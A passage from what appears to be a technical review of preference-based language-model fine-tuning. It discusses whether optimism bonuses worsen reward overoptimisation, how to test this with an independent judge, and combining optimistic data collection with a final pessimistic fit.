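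To measure whether the bonus worsens overoptimisation, researchers would need a second judge, preferably human, that plays no part in training. They could then compare both judges' scores as the policy moves away from the reference model, with and without the bonus. Cen and colleagues' online summarisation test cannot show this, because the same model, PaLM2-XS, judged responses during training and scored the results. Li and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring, since GPT-4 evaluations showed no clear increase in nonsense and the largest gains came when a program checked the answers. However, their bonus was very weak. The way the methods work suggests that a stronger bonus would make overoptimisation worse, but these experiments do not settle the question.

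### Optimistic during collection, pessimistic at the end

Chi and colleagues describe the best way to apply optimism and pessimism to language models as an open area of research, and Liu and colleagues suggest combining RPO with exploratory data collection as future work. One natural combination is to bias the reward upward while the learner can still collect comparisons to correct an overestimate, and downward after the last comparison, when the dataset is fixed and choosing the final policy is an offline problem. Xie and colleagues set XPO's α to zero in the last round, but this reasoning implies a negative value.

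In the two-response example, an optimistic learner that has no data and chooses between the two beliefs writes the rare response 45% of the time to test it. If its budget ran out then, it would release a policy that relies on a response nobody had judged. A final pessimistic fit, with the reference model as π_cal, would return the rate to 10%.

A downward bias would guard against missing data but hardly at all against a mistaken judge. If a rare response has won 73 of 100 comparisons, a pessimistic bias with α = 5 lowers its estimated lead by only about 0.03, because the biased reward must still fit those comparisons. To protect against the judge's errors, the learner would have to allow for wrong verdicts, or people would have to recheck some of them. Rechecking would be most useful for high scores given to responses that the reference model rarely writes.
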